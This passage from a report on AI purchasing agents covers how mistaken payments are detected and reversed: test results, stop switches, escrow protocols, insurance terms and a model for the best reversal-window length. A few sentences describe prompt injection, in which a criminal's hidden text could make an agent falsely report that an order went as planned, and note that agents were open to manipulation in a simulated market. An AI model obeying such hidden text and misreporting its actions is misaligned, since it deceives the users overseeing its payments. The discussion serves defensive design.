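| Poor judgement | The agent pays $70 for a cartridge that other shops sell for $40 | A price comparison that nobody may ever make |

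Software can find wrong amounts and duplicates quickly because it only has to compare two records, but they have to be the right records. In the original cartridge order, the payment matched the invoice, so only a comparison with the manager's request for 10 would reveal the error.

The checking software should also be separate from the agent. An agent that misread "10" as "100" when placing an order may make the same mistake when reviewing it. A manipulated agent's review is even less reliable, because the criminal's hidden text could include an instruction to report that everything went as planned.

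Wrong goods and poor judgement are harder for software to recognise, because nobody may have written down what the user wanted in enough detail. A cartridge might match the wording of the request and still not fit the printer. PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop* predicts that the usual test of trust in these agents will be as mundane as a wrong order arriving. A delay of an hour or a day does very little to catch such an error.

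### What tests of buying agents have found

Tests of AI models on shopping and trading tasks suggest that bad choices are common. In November 2026, Visa published results for 22 models from 12 companies on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 990 runs. To pass, the model had to find out through conversation what the customer needed, including details the customer had not mentioned, and buy nothing if no product was suitable.

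The models failed 42.8% of the runs, ranging from about 18% for the best model to about 71% for the worst. In 54% of the failed runs the model still bought something, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that did not meet Visa's standard. The share of customers who would have been unhappy may be lower, because Visa also failed models that bought a suitable product without asking enough questions.

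The results also varied between attempts. A model passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. About two in five successful runs therefore came from a model that failed the same task on another attempt. A user whose agent has bought one television well cannot safely assume that it will do so again.

Visa has an interest in these findings because it sells services meant to make agents' purchases safer. The tests did not cover checkout or payment, so they don't show how often agents pay twice or pay the wrong company. They mostly measure errors that users would discover after delivery, if at all.

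Agents that handle business purchasing make other mistakes that buyers discover late. Alibaba.com, an online wholesale marketplace, tested 13 models on 107 tasks of the kind its merchants do. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 61.7% of them, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*. The agents had trouble with multi-stage shipping routes, return disputes, and landed costs (the full cost of goods, including freight and import duties). If an agent leaves out the duty, the buyer may learn of it only when the goods reach customs.

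When Microsoft tested AI agents against each other in a simulated market, the Magentic Marketplace, the agents were open to manipulation, according to *Agentic AI Is Still Prone to Human-Type Mistakes* (Nawrocki, 2025). Newer models may resist manipulation better. A manipulated agent's payment can look like any other purchase until the goods fail to arrive, so the error can be hard to detect before then.

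None of these tests measured how long a person would take to notice an error, which is the most important input to the detection model. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by giving volunteers an agent that makes planted mistakes, sending them the usual notifications, and recording when they complain.

### When agents act faster than people can check

Central banks expect agents to make human checking harder. *Agentic Payments* (2026), by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, explains that a highly autonomous agent can choose when and how to pay. Traditional payment software always produces the same output from the same input, but agents built on language models work with probabilities, so their decisions are not always predictable or repeatable. The Bundesbank lists wrong decisions and manipulation among the risks, though it notes that agent payments still have only a small market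 share.

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes how an agent might retry a payment in an unexpected way, send far too many requests, or trigger a payment that nobody intended. It therefore argues that payment systems themselves need ways to detect errors.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that she expected agents to operate at scale and speed. She thought it unlikely that a person could check everything they do. She also said that who pays for erroneous transactions is one of the biggest issues for regulators and industry.

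If people can't approve every payment, automatic checks or later human review must find most errors. In the detection model, if software flags unusual payments and the manager responds to alerts within 10 minutes on average, a one-hour window lets her stop almost every flagged error. If she instead relies on checking the bank account once a week, she can stop very few errors within that hour.

Alerts also lose their value if people ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff did in 2012 with the emails that mentioned its software fault. A user who gets 30 notifications a day from an agent may start to ignore them too.

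When many users run the same faulty agent, one of them could discover the error sooner than a single user would alone. Suppose an update makes an agent confuse 10 with 100 at 1,000 offices simultaneously, and each office's manager takes a day on average to notice. If the managers' detection times are independent and exponentially distributed, the first manager notices after about 86 seconds on average (one day divided by 1,000). If that manager complained and the agent's provider recognised that the fault was general, it could warn the other 999 offices while they could still cancel.

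The company running the agent would probably need several complaints before it suspected a common cause. The managers would also notice the errors later if they were all waiting for deliveries. But a window of a few hours could be more useful against a shared fault than against an isolated mistake if the company collects complaints quickly and can reach its users.

Breeden also raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A similar switch for a purchasing agent would prevent new mistakes but might not stop payments the agent had already requested.

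### Stopping an agent does not recall its payments

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines that gap with the example of a travel business. Its agent asks to pay $200 for a hotel room. The business's payment service approves the payment and sends it to a payment provider, but no reply comes back in time. The business pauses the agent to investigate.

Pausing the agent prevents new requests but doesn't affect the $200 payment it already requested. That payment may still be waiting at the provider and go through minutes later, or the provider may have already paid the hotel and only its reply got lost. The business has to find out both which payments have already happened and whether any earlier payment can still go through, because answering one question doesn't answer the other.

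Nandi and colleagues propose a payment service that follows three rules:

- It records each payment before giving anyone the power to carry it out.
- When the business wants to stop, it closes the record to new payments, a step they call a fence.
- It then follows up every payment in the record until each has either gone through or lost any chance of doing so.

Their argument uses three sets of payments: J contains those in the record, R those that can still happen, and E those that have happened. Because the service records every payment first, R and E never contain anything missing from J. The fence fixes J, so once R is empty, no further payment can occur. If the provider also reports truthfully on every payment in J, the business knows exactly what it has spent.

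The proof was checked with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Lean was also used to show that the fence alone is not enough, because a payment that the service approved before the fence can still go through afterwards.

The researchers then built the service and tested it against a simulated provider. Across 864 different orderings of events, it correctly settled 768 and left 96 open because a payment might still have gone through. In other tests, scripted agents kept repeating their requests, but the service never sent the same payment twice. An ordinary agent that receives no reply might book and pay again, and the business would then owe $400 for one room.

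The guarantee fails if an employee or a second program can pay without going through the service, because that payment would not appear in the record. It also depends on a real provider reporting as accurately as the simulated one. Nandi and colleagues leave out refunds and legal finality, so their method would show that the business had paid the hotel but would not recover the money.

The timing matters if the business has a right to reverse payments. Suppose it can reverse any payment within an hour. It pauses the agent at 2 p.m., but the hotel payment still goes through at 2:05, without a reply. If the staff assume the pause stopped everything and don't check the accounts until the next morning, they will be too late, because the right to reverse the payment expired at 3:05 p.m. To find out in time, they would have had to ask the provider directly. In the tests, agents that only repeated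 a request or looked up its stored status learned nothing new about what had happened.

A stop switch combined with a hold could be much stronger than either alone. If an agent makes 60 mistaken payments an hour, each for $50, and the bank holds each payment for two hours, then after the first two hours 120 payments worth $6,000 will be pending at any time. A manager who stops the agent and has the right to cancel pending payments can cancel all 120. If the two hours are only a settlement lag and she has no right to cancel, all 120 will still go through.

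### What happens during the window

A reversal returns money, but it doesn't undo what other people have done since the payment. Suppose the supplier ships the 100 cartridges four hours after the order, and the office has two days to reverse the payment. A manager who notices the error after an hour can cancel everything at almost no cost. If she notices the next day, she can still take back the $4,000, but the boxes are on a truck, and someone has to pay to return 90 cartridges.

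The detection model can include this by letting C be the time until someone acts on the payment in a way that is costly to undo. The office can completely undo the error only if the manager notices it before either W or C has passed. If she takes a day on average, she notices 86% of errors within the two-day window but only 15% within the first four hours. She notices the other 71% later in the window, when she can still recover the money but somebody has to deal with the shipment.

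A longer window would only give her more time to take back the money after the supplier had shipped, so it would not change the 15%. To raise the share of errors she can undo completely, she would have to notice them sooner, or the supplier would have to ship later.

Later transactions can spread the effects of the error to people who never dealt with the office. Suppose the supplier's software responds to the drop in stock by ordering 90 replacement cartridges from a wholesaler at $30 each. The office then reverses its payment and returns 90 cartridges. The supplier now has 90 more than he planned for and owes the wholesaler $2,700. The office's right to reverse its payment does not entitle the supplier to cancel his order with the wholesaler.

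Lobstar Wilde's mistake also affected everyone else who held the tokens, because the recipient's sale lowered the price. Reversing the transfer would not have compensated anyone who sold at the lowest price.

One mistake can also lead to several purchases with different refund rules. Suppose an AI travel agent books a $500 flight and a $200 hotel for the wrong weekend. The business notices that evening and cancels the hotel, but the flight is nonrefundable. The reversal window on the hotel payment lets the business recover only $200 of the $700 it spent.

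Automation by sellers will probably shorten C. A warehouse worker may take four hours to start on an order, but software can reserve stock, buy materials and book a courier within seconds. Sellers of digital goods deliver at once, and a buyer who has read a report or used an hour of computing cannot return it. For these purchases, the office would have to catch the agent's error before the order goes out.

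## How can a reversal window be built into payments by AI agents?

A payment protocol can create a reversal window by holding the buyer's money in escrow for a set period and specifying who may return it. Existing designs for AI agents mainly protect buyers when a seller fails to deliver. They would need another rule to protect buyers whose agent ordered the wrong thing. How long the window should last depends on the size of the payment, the cost of waiting and how quickly someone would notice an error.

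### Rollbacks of agents' actions

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes rollbacks, tools that void or undo an agent's actions. For payments, it suggests that two users could let their agents trade on condition that an independent monitor may reverse the deal if one agent has manipulated the other. Rollbacks could also withdraw a message that spreads malicious instructions between agents, or restore a company's pay records after an agent has changed them by mistake.

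GoEX, which Patil and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt at an undo function for language models. According to Chan and colleagues, it can restore an earlier saved state. This works if the mistake is in the company's own records, as it was with Citigroup's $81 trillion entry. But restoring an old copy of the office's accounts would not bring back the $4,000 that the supplier received for 100 printer cartridges.

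Few agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's memory or compensate for a half-finished task, so even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey covers agents' stored information, not payment systems, so it is only weak evidence of how often payments can be reversed.

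Ding and colleagues also point out that undoing an action depends on records made at the time. Suppose an agent stores a false account number for a supplier and uses it for 30 payments before anyone notices. The office can easily find those payments only if the agent recorded where it got the account number each time.

Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to be useful even if few organisations adopt them. That is plausible for a company's internal records, but a payer can reverse a payment only if the recipient or an intermediary has accepted a rule that allows it.

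The supplier may have good reasons to refuse. Demand would be harder to predict if cancellation rates varied widely. A supplier who expects customers to cancel 5% of orders every month can plan for it, but if the share jumps to 30% because a faulty update affected many customers' agents, the supplier is left with stock they cannot sell. Reviewing cancellation requests also costs money. A reversal cannot undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot under an agent's control, so these call for prevention or compensation.

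Rollbacks could also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A user who can easily take back a payment has less reason to watch her agent, and its developer has less reason to build monitoring tools. Whoever runs the reversal scheme then covers the resulting losses.

### Would insurance terms keep users careful?

Chan and colleagues suggest that insurance terms might reduce moral hazard. Users could reverse payments only if they paid a premium (a fee for cover), a deductible (the first part of each loss), a co-payment (a further contribution to each claim) or some combination of these. The paper offers no evidence that these would work, but an example with assumed figures shows how each could affect a user.

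Suppose an office's agent makes payments of $1,000 each, and 0.5% of them are complete mistakes. The manager can check each payment beforehand, which takes $1 worth of her time and cuts the error rate to 0.1%. This avoids an average loss of $4 per payment. The table assumes that if she has the right to reverse payments, she notices any remaining mistake in time to do so.

| Terms of reversal | What checking saves the office per payment | Is it worth $1 of her time? |
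|---|---|---|
| No right to reverse | $4.00 | Yes |
| Free reversal | $0 | No |
| Fixed premium | $0 | No |
| $100 deductible | $0.40 | No |
| $300 deductible | $1.20 | Yes |
| 30% co-payment | $1.20 | Yes |

The fixed premium doesn't encourage the manager to check, because the office pays it whether or not she does. A premium that rose after each claim could work better. A deductible has to exceed $250 to make checking worthwhile, so the office would bear more than a quarter of each loss. The terms that keep her careful therefore also remove much of the office's protection.

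Moral hazard matters much less for small purchases. On a $40 order, checking would save only $0.16 even without a right of reversal, so the manager would not check. A scheme could let users reverse such payments for free without making users much more careless, though it would still have to pay for handling the requests.

These charges also fall on the user, though the developer has more control over how often the agent confuses 10 with 100. A deductible paid by the office costs the developer nothing directly. If the developer paid a premium based on the agent's record of errors, it would have a stronger reason to fix the fault. Chan and colleagues leave open whether access to rollbacks should depend on how reliable the agent is.

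### Why a basic x402 payment is final at once

The x402 protocol is named after the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required". When an agent requests a market report from a website that uses x402, the site replies with this code and a price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment and sends its request again. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain, and the site delivers the report.

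In x402's basic scheme, "exact", the money goes directly to the seller, and the payment is as final as any other blockchain payment. Under another scheme, "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Under a third, "batch-settlement", the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each purchase, and the seller later redeems many vouchers together. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, none of the three schemes includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver.

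*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes x402 as a way to carry out payments, not a standard for escrow. A developer who wants a delay therefore has to add it separately. x402 can still move the money once another system has decided that a payment or refund is due.

### Escrow with authorise and capture

Hotels already separate these steps when they take cards. At check-in, a hotel may ask the guest's bank to set aside $300. At check-out, the hotel collects the $240 the guest owes, and the bank releases the rest.

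In 2025, Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify brought this method to stablecoins with the Commerce Payments Protocol. A smart contract holds the money, and a company called the operator tells the contract when to pay the seller or return the money. The contract limits what the operator can do, so the operator cannot send the money to an address of its choice.

The table shows what would happen to the $4,000 for the cartridges. "Authorise" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because it includes moving the money into escrow.

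| Operation | Who uses it | What happens to the $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The operator, with the buyer's signed permission | It moves from the office's wallet to the contract for a limited time |
| Capture | The operator | The contract pays the supplier, minus any fee |
| Void | The operator, before capture | The contract returns the money to the office |
| Reclaim | The buyer, after the time limit and if there has been no capture | The office takes the money back without anyone's consent |
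| Refund | The operator, after capture | The office gets some or all of the money back from the supplier or another agreed source |

A sixth operation, "charge", combines authorise and capture for sales that need no delay. Refunds have their own deadline, after which a captured payment is final.

With a three-day time limit, the office can reclaim its $4,000 on the fourth day if the supplier never ships and the operator does nothing. The supplier benefits too, because he can see before shipping that the money is there and that the office cannot withdraw it until then.

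The contract helps much less with an agent's mistake. For the manager, the three days then work more like a settlement lag than a reversal window. If she notices after an hour that the agent ordered 100 cartridges, she cannot reclaim the money until the three days have passed, so she has to ask the operator to void the payment. If the supplier ships first, the operator can capture the $4,000 as usual.

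Two more rules could give her a real chance to cancel. The operator would have to void the payment if she asked within an agreed period, such as 24 hours, and the supplier would not ship until that period ended. She could then cancel at little cost. The supplier would ship a day later, but never while she could still cancel this way.

### Three deadlines and a safety margin

Escrow creates a timing problem because sellers set their own time limits. An online shop often reserves stock for a customer for a few hours. If the reservation ends while the money is still in escrow, another customer may buy the cartridges. If the escrow ends first, the supplier may ship them just as the office reclaims its money. The Commerce Payments Protocol does not coordinate the escrow and reservation time limits.

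*Agentic Settlement Protocol* builds on that kind of escrow and proposes three deadlines:

- The issuance deadline is the last moment at which the operator's software may tell the seller's system to commit to the order, for instance by shipping it.
- The escrow expiry is the moment from which the buyer can reclaim the money.
- The inventory expiry is the moment when the seller's reservation ends.

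The issuance deadline comes before the escrow expiry by more than a safety margin, M, which gives the operator time to capture the payment:

M = submission time + inclusion time + finality time + clock drift

issuance deadline + M < escrow expiry ≤ inventory expiry − clock drift

Submission time is how long the operator needs to send the capture to the blockchain. Inclusion time is the wait until a block contains it, and finality time is the further wait until that block is final. Clock drift is the largest expected difference between the blockchain's clock and ordinary time.

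If these four take at most 30, 60, 10 and 5 seconds, the margin is 105 seconds. If the office can reclaim its money at 3:00:00 p.m., the operator's software must stop issuing orders just before 2:58:15. The capture of the last order is then final before 3 p.m., even if every step takes as long as allowed. The supplier's reservation has to last until at least 3:00:05, to allow for clock drift.

The protocol's own settings are more cautious, allowing 60 seconds for submission, 120 for inclusion and 30 for clock drift. Including the time for finality, the margin is less than five minutes.

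The operator's program refuses to place an order after the issuance deadline, and the contract rejects a capture if the order's receipt is dated after the deadline. But the operator's program signs the receipt, so the contract could not detect a false date. For shipped goods, the document acknowledges that the receipt also proves only that the operator reported a shipment. The buyer has a limited time, such as 24 hours, to challenge the receipt by showing that the seller's records do not match it. The buyer could not use this challenge to reverse the mistaken cartridge order, because the records would correctly show 100 cartridges.

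The margin can also be too short. If an outage delays the capture past 3 p.m., the office can reclaim its money even though the supplier has already shipped. The protocol then requires the operator to pay the supplier from its own pool, so the supplier must trust that the operator is solvent. A longer margin makes such losses less likely but rules out more sellers. For example, a booking system that reserves an appointment for only three minutes could not use escrow with a five-minute margin.

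### The cost of coordinating deadlines

Coordinating the deadlines adds complexity. If the supplier's system doesn't reply to an instruction to ship, the operator has to find out what happened before repeating it, as with the unanswered hotel payment. Some shops cannot reserve stock until a customer has committed the money. The operator then has to estimate how long the reservation will last, and void the payment and start again if the reservation turns out to be shorter.

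The operator also has to limit the refunds it may need to cover if a seller fails, so the protocol reserves part of that limit whenever it issues a quote. Suppose a seller has already used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit, and 100 buyers request quotes for $1,000 orders at the same moment. If the software checked each quote only against past sales, it could approve all 100 and leave the operator exposed to $190,000 in refunds.

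Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to these checks, which can also fail. An outage at the operator could delay captures for many sellers at once, and they would all then claim on the same pool.

Nobody has measured how well the protocol works in practice. The document is a draft from August 2026 by staff of XDC AI, the company that would operate the first version. They plan to test it by deliberately causing faults, such as crashing the operator's system after an order has shipped but before the payment is captured.

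A 24-hour cancellation period would make the timing harder still, because the supplier would have to reserve the stock for more than a day. According to the draft, reservations typically last minutes for appointments, hours for stock, and hours or days for travel, so many sellers would need to change how they take orders.

For the cartridge order, the refund rules may be more useful than the escrow. After capture, the seller's policy determines how much the buyer gets back, and the contract can carry out refunds for at least 30 days by default. The office gets nothing if the supplier does not accept returns. Otherwise, the refund for the 90 unwanted cartridges comes from the supplier's account if possible, then from reserves like those card acquirers keep, and finally from the operator's pool.

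### Insurance, reversible tokens and arbiters

Escrow does not work for every task, because some agents need the money before anyone can judge the result. An agent that exchanges currency, for instance, needs the currency before it can trade. Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard for such cases. It keeps the agent's fee in escrow and lets the user insure the money the agent handles.

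In one example, a user named Andy wants an AI agent to convert $10 into Canadian dollars, and the agent's provider charges a $2 fee. An underwriter, a firm that takes on risk for a price, charges Andy a $0.20 premium and asks the provider for $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter reimburses Andy up to an agreed limit, and the provider may lose its collateral. If Andy declines the insurance, he must explicitly accept the whole risk before the agent can receive his $10.

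Like the British reimbursement of scam victims, this compensates the payer and can leave the original payment final. It could cover the cartridge order if the agent's provider had agreed with the office to buy exactly 10. If the only agreement was the agent's agreement with the supplier to buy 100, an evaluator would conclude that the supplier had done what he promised.

Hua and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that publishes the standard's code, tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. They chose the input figures, including an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected loss, users insured 44.6% of jobs, and insurance cut average losses by 61%. When the premium was twice as high, users insured only 12.6% of jobs, and insurance cut average losses by 24%.

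The result suggests a problem for the insurance terms that Chan and colleagues propose, because users may decline cover if it costs much more than their expected loss. But the underwriter in the simulation lost money at the lower premium, so it would need to charge somewhat more. The simulation had no deductibles and did not let users become more or less careful, so it did not test moral hazard.

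Another approach is to make the token itself reversible, as Stanford University researchers proposed in 2022 with a design called ERC-20R. The recipient gets the tokens immediately, but for a limited time the payer can ask a panel of judges to freeze them and then return them. The freeze can follow tokens that a thief has passed on, much as Brazil's Pix now traces stolen money. The researchers designed it for theft, so judges might have no reason to take money from a supplier who shipped what the agent ordered by mistake. Even honest recipients could not fully rely on their money until the period ended.

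In 2025 the stablecoin issuer Circle published Refund Protocol, a design closer to escrow. A contract holds the payment for a set time, during which an arbiter can refund the buyer. The arbiter's rules determine whether this would help with an agent's mistake. An arbiter who considers only whether the goods were delivered would let the supplier keep the $4,000. One who could also consider the manager's signed mandate for 10 cartridges might order a partial refund, but someone would still have to pay for returning the other 90.

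### How long should the window be?

A longer window lets users catch more errors but makes everyone wait longer. The detection model from the previous section can be extended to find the length with the lowest expected cost. The window, W, and the average detection time, T, are both in hours here, and there are four new quantities:

- p is the probability that a payment is mistaken.
- L is the loss if nobody corrects the mistake.
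- r is the share of the loss that the payer recovers if she notices in time.
- c is the cost of each hour of delay.

Waiting costs cW. Without a window, mistakes cost pL per payment on average. A window saves pLr multiplied by the share of errors that the user notices in time, which is 1 − e^(−W/T). The total is:

expected cost = cW + pL − pLr × (1 − e^(−W/T))

It pays to lengthen the window as long as a little more time saves more than it costs. At the best length the two are equal:

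(pLr/T) × e^(−W/T) = c

Solving for W gives:

W = T × ln(pLr / (cT))

If this is negative, the best window is zero, because even the first minute costs more than it saves.

Suppose 0.5% of payments are mistaken, the payer recovers 90% of the loss if she notices in time, each hour of delay costs $0.02, and detection takes six hours on average. If a mistake would lose the whole of a $1,000 payment, pLr is $4.50 and cT is $0.12. The best window is 6 × ln(37.5), or about 22 hours. This reduces the expected cost per payment from $5 to $1.05, of which $0.43 is the cost of waiting.

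For a $5 payment, pLr is about $0.02, less than the $0.12 for cT, so the payment should go through at once. The same applies to any payment below about $27. Above that amount, each doubling of the payment adds about four hours to the wait. A $4,000 payment should therefore wait about 30 hours, only eight more than a $1,000 payment.

Detection time has a larger effect. The next table keeps the other assumptions for a $1,000 payment.

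| Average detection time | Best window | Errors noticed in time | Expected cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.2 hours | 99.9% | $0.53 |
| 6 hours | 22 hours | 97% | $1.05 |
| 1 day | 54 hours | 89% | $2.05 |
| 1 week | 49 hours | 25% | $4.84 |
| 10 days | None | None | $5.00 |

As the user takes longer to notice errors, the best reversal window at first gets longer, because she needs more time. But if she takes a week on average, she catches so few errors in each extra hour that the best window becomes slightly shorter. If she takes more than about nine days on average, no window is worth its cost. Alerts that cut the average from a day to 10 minutes would save about $1.50 per payment and get the seller his money two days sooner.

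These results rest on the detection model's main simplification, that the user is equally likely to notice an error in any hour. They are also calculated for each payment separately, so they don't account for repeated errors.

The advice to send small payments at once depends on the assumption that an hour's delay costs $0.02 whatever the amount. If the cost of delay were proportional to the payment, L would cancel out of the formula, and a $5 payment should also wait 22 hours. Interest is proportional to the payment, but at 5% a year it comes to only about $0.006 an hour on $1,000. Other costs do not depend on the amount. For example, an agent that needs a $5 report to finish a task is held up just as long as one that needs a $1,000 report.

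The share of a loss that the payer can recover may also fall during the window. If the supplier ships after four hours and the payer can then recover only half of the loss, the best window shrinks from 22 hours to 18.

Moral hazard would also raise the expected cost. If the manager relies on the 22-hour window and checks less often, so that her average detection time doubles to 12 hours, the expected cost rises from $1.05 to $1.67. She would still lose much less than the $5 average without a window. But the calculation leaves out buyers who cancel for other reasons, such as finding a lower price elsewhere.

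The buyer and seller may also disagree about how long the window should be, because the buyer gets most of the benefit while the seller bears much of the cost of waiting. A buyer who pays nothing for the delay would want the longest possible window. The seller could address this by charging for the window. In the $1,000 example, a 22-hour window saves the buyer an average of $4.38 in losses and costs $0.43 in delay. If the seller bears the whole cost of the delay, both would gain from a window with a $2 fee.
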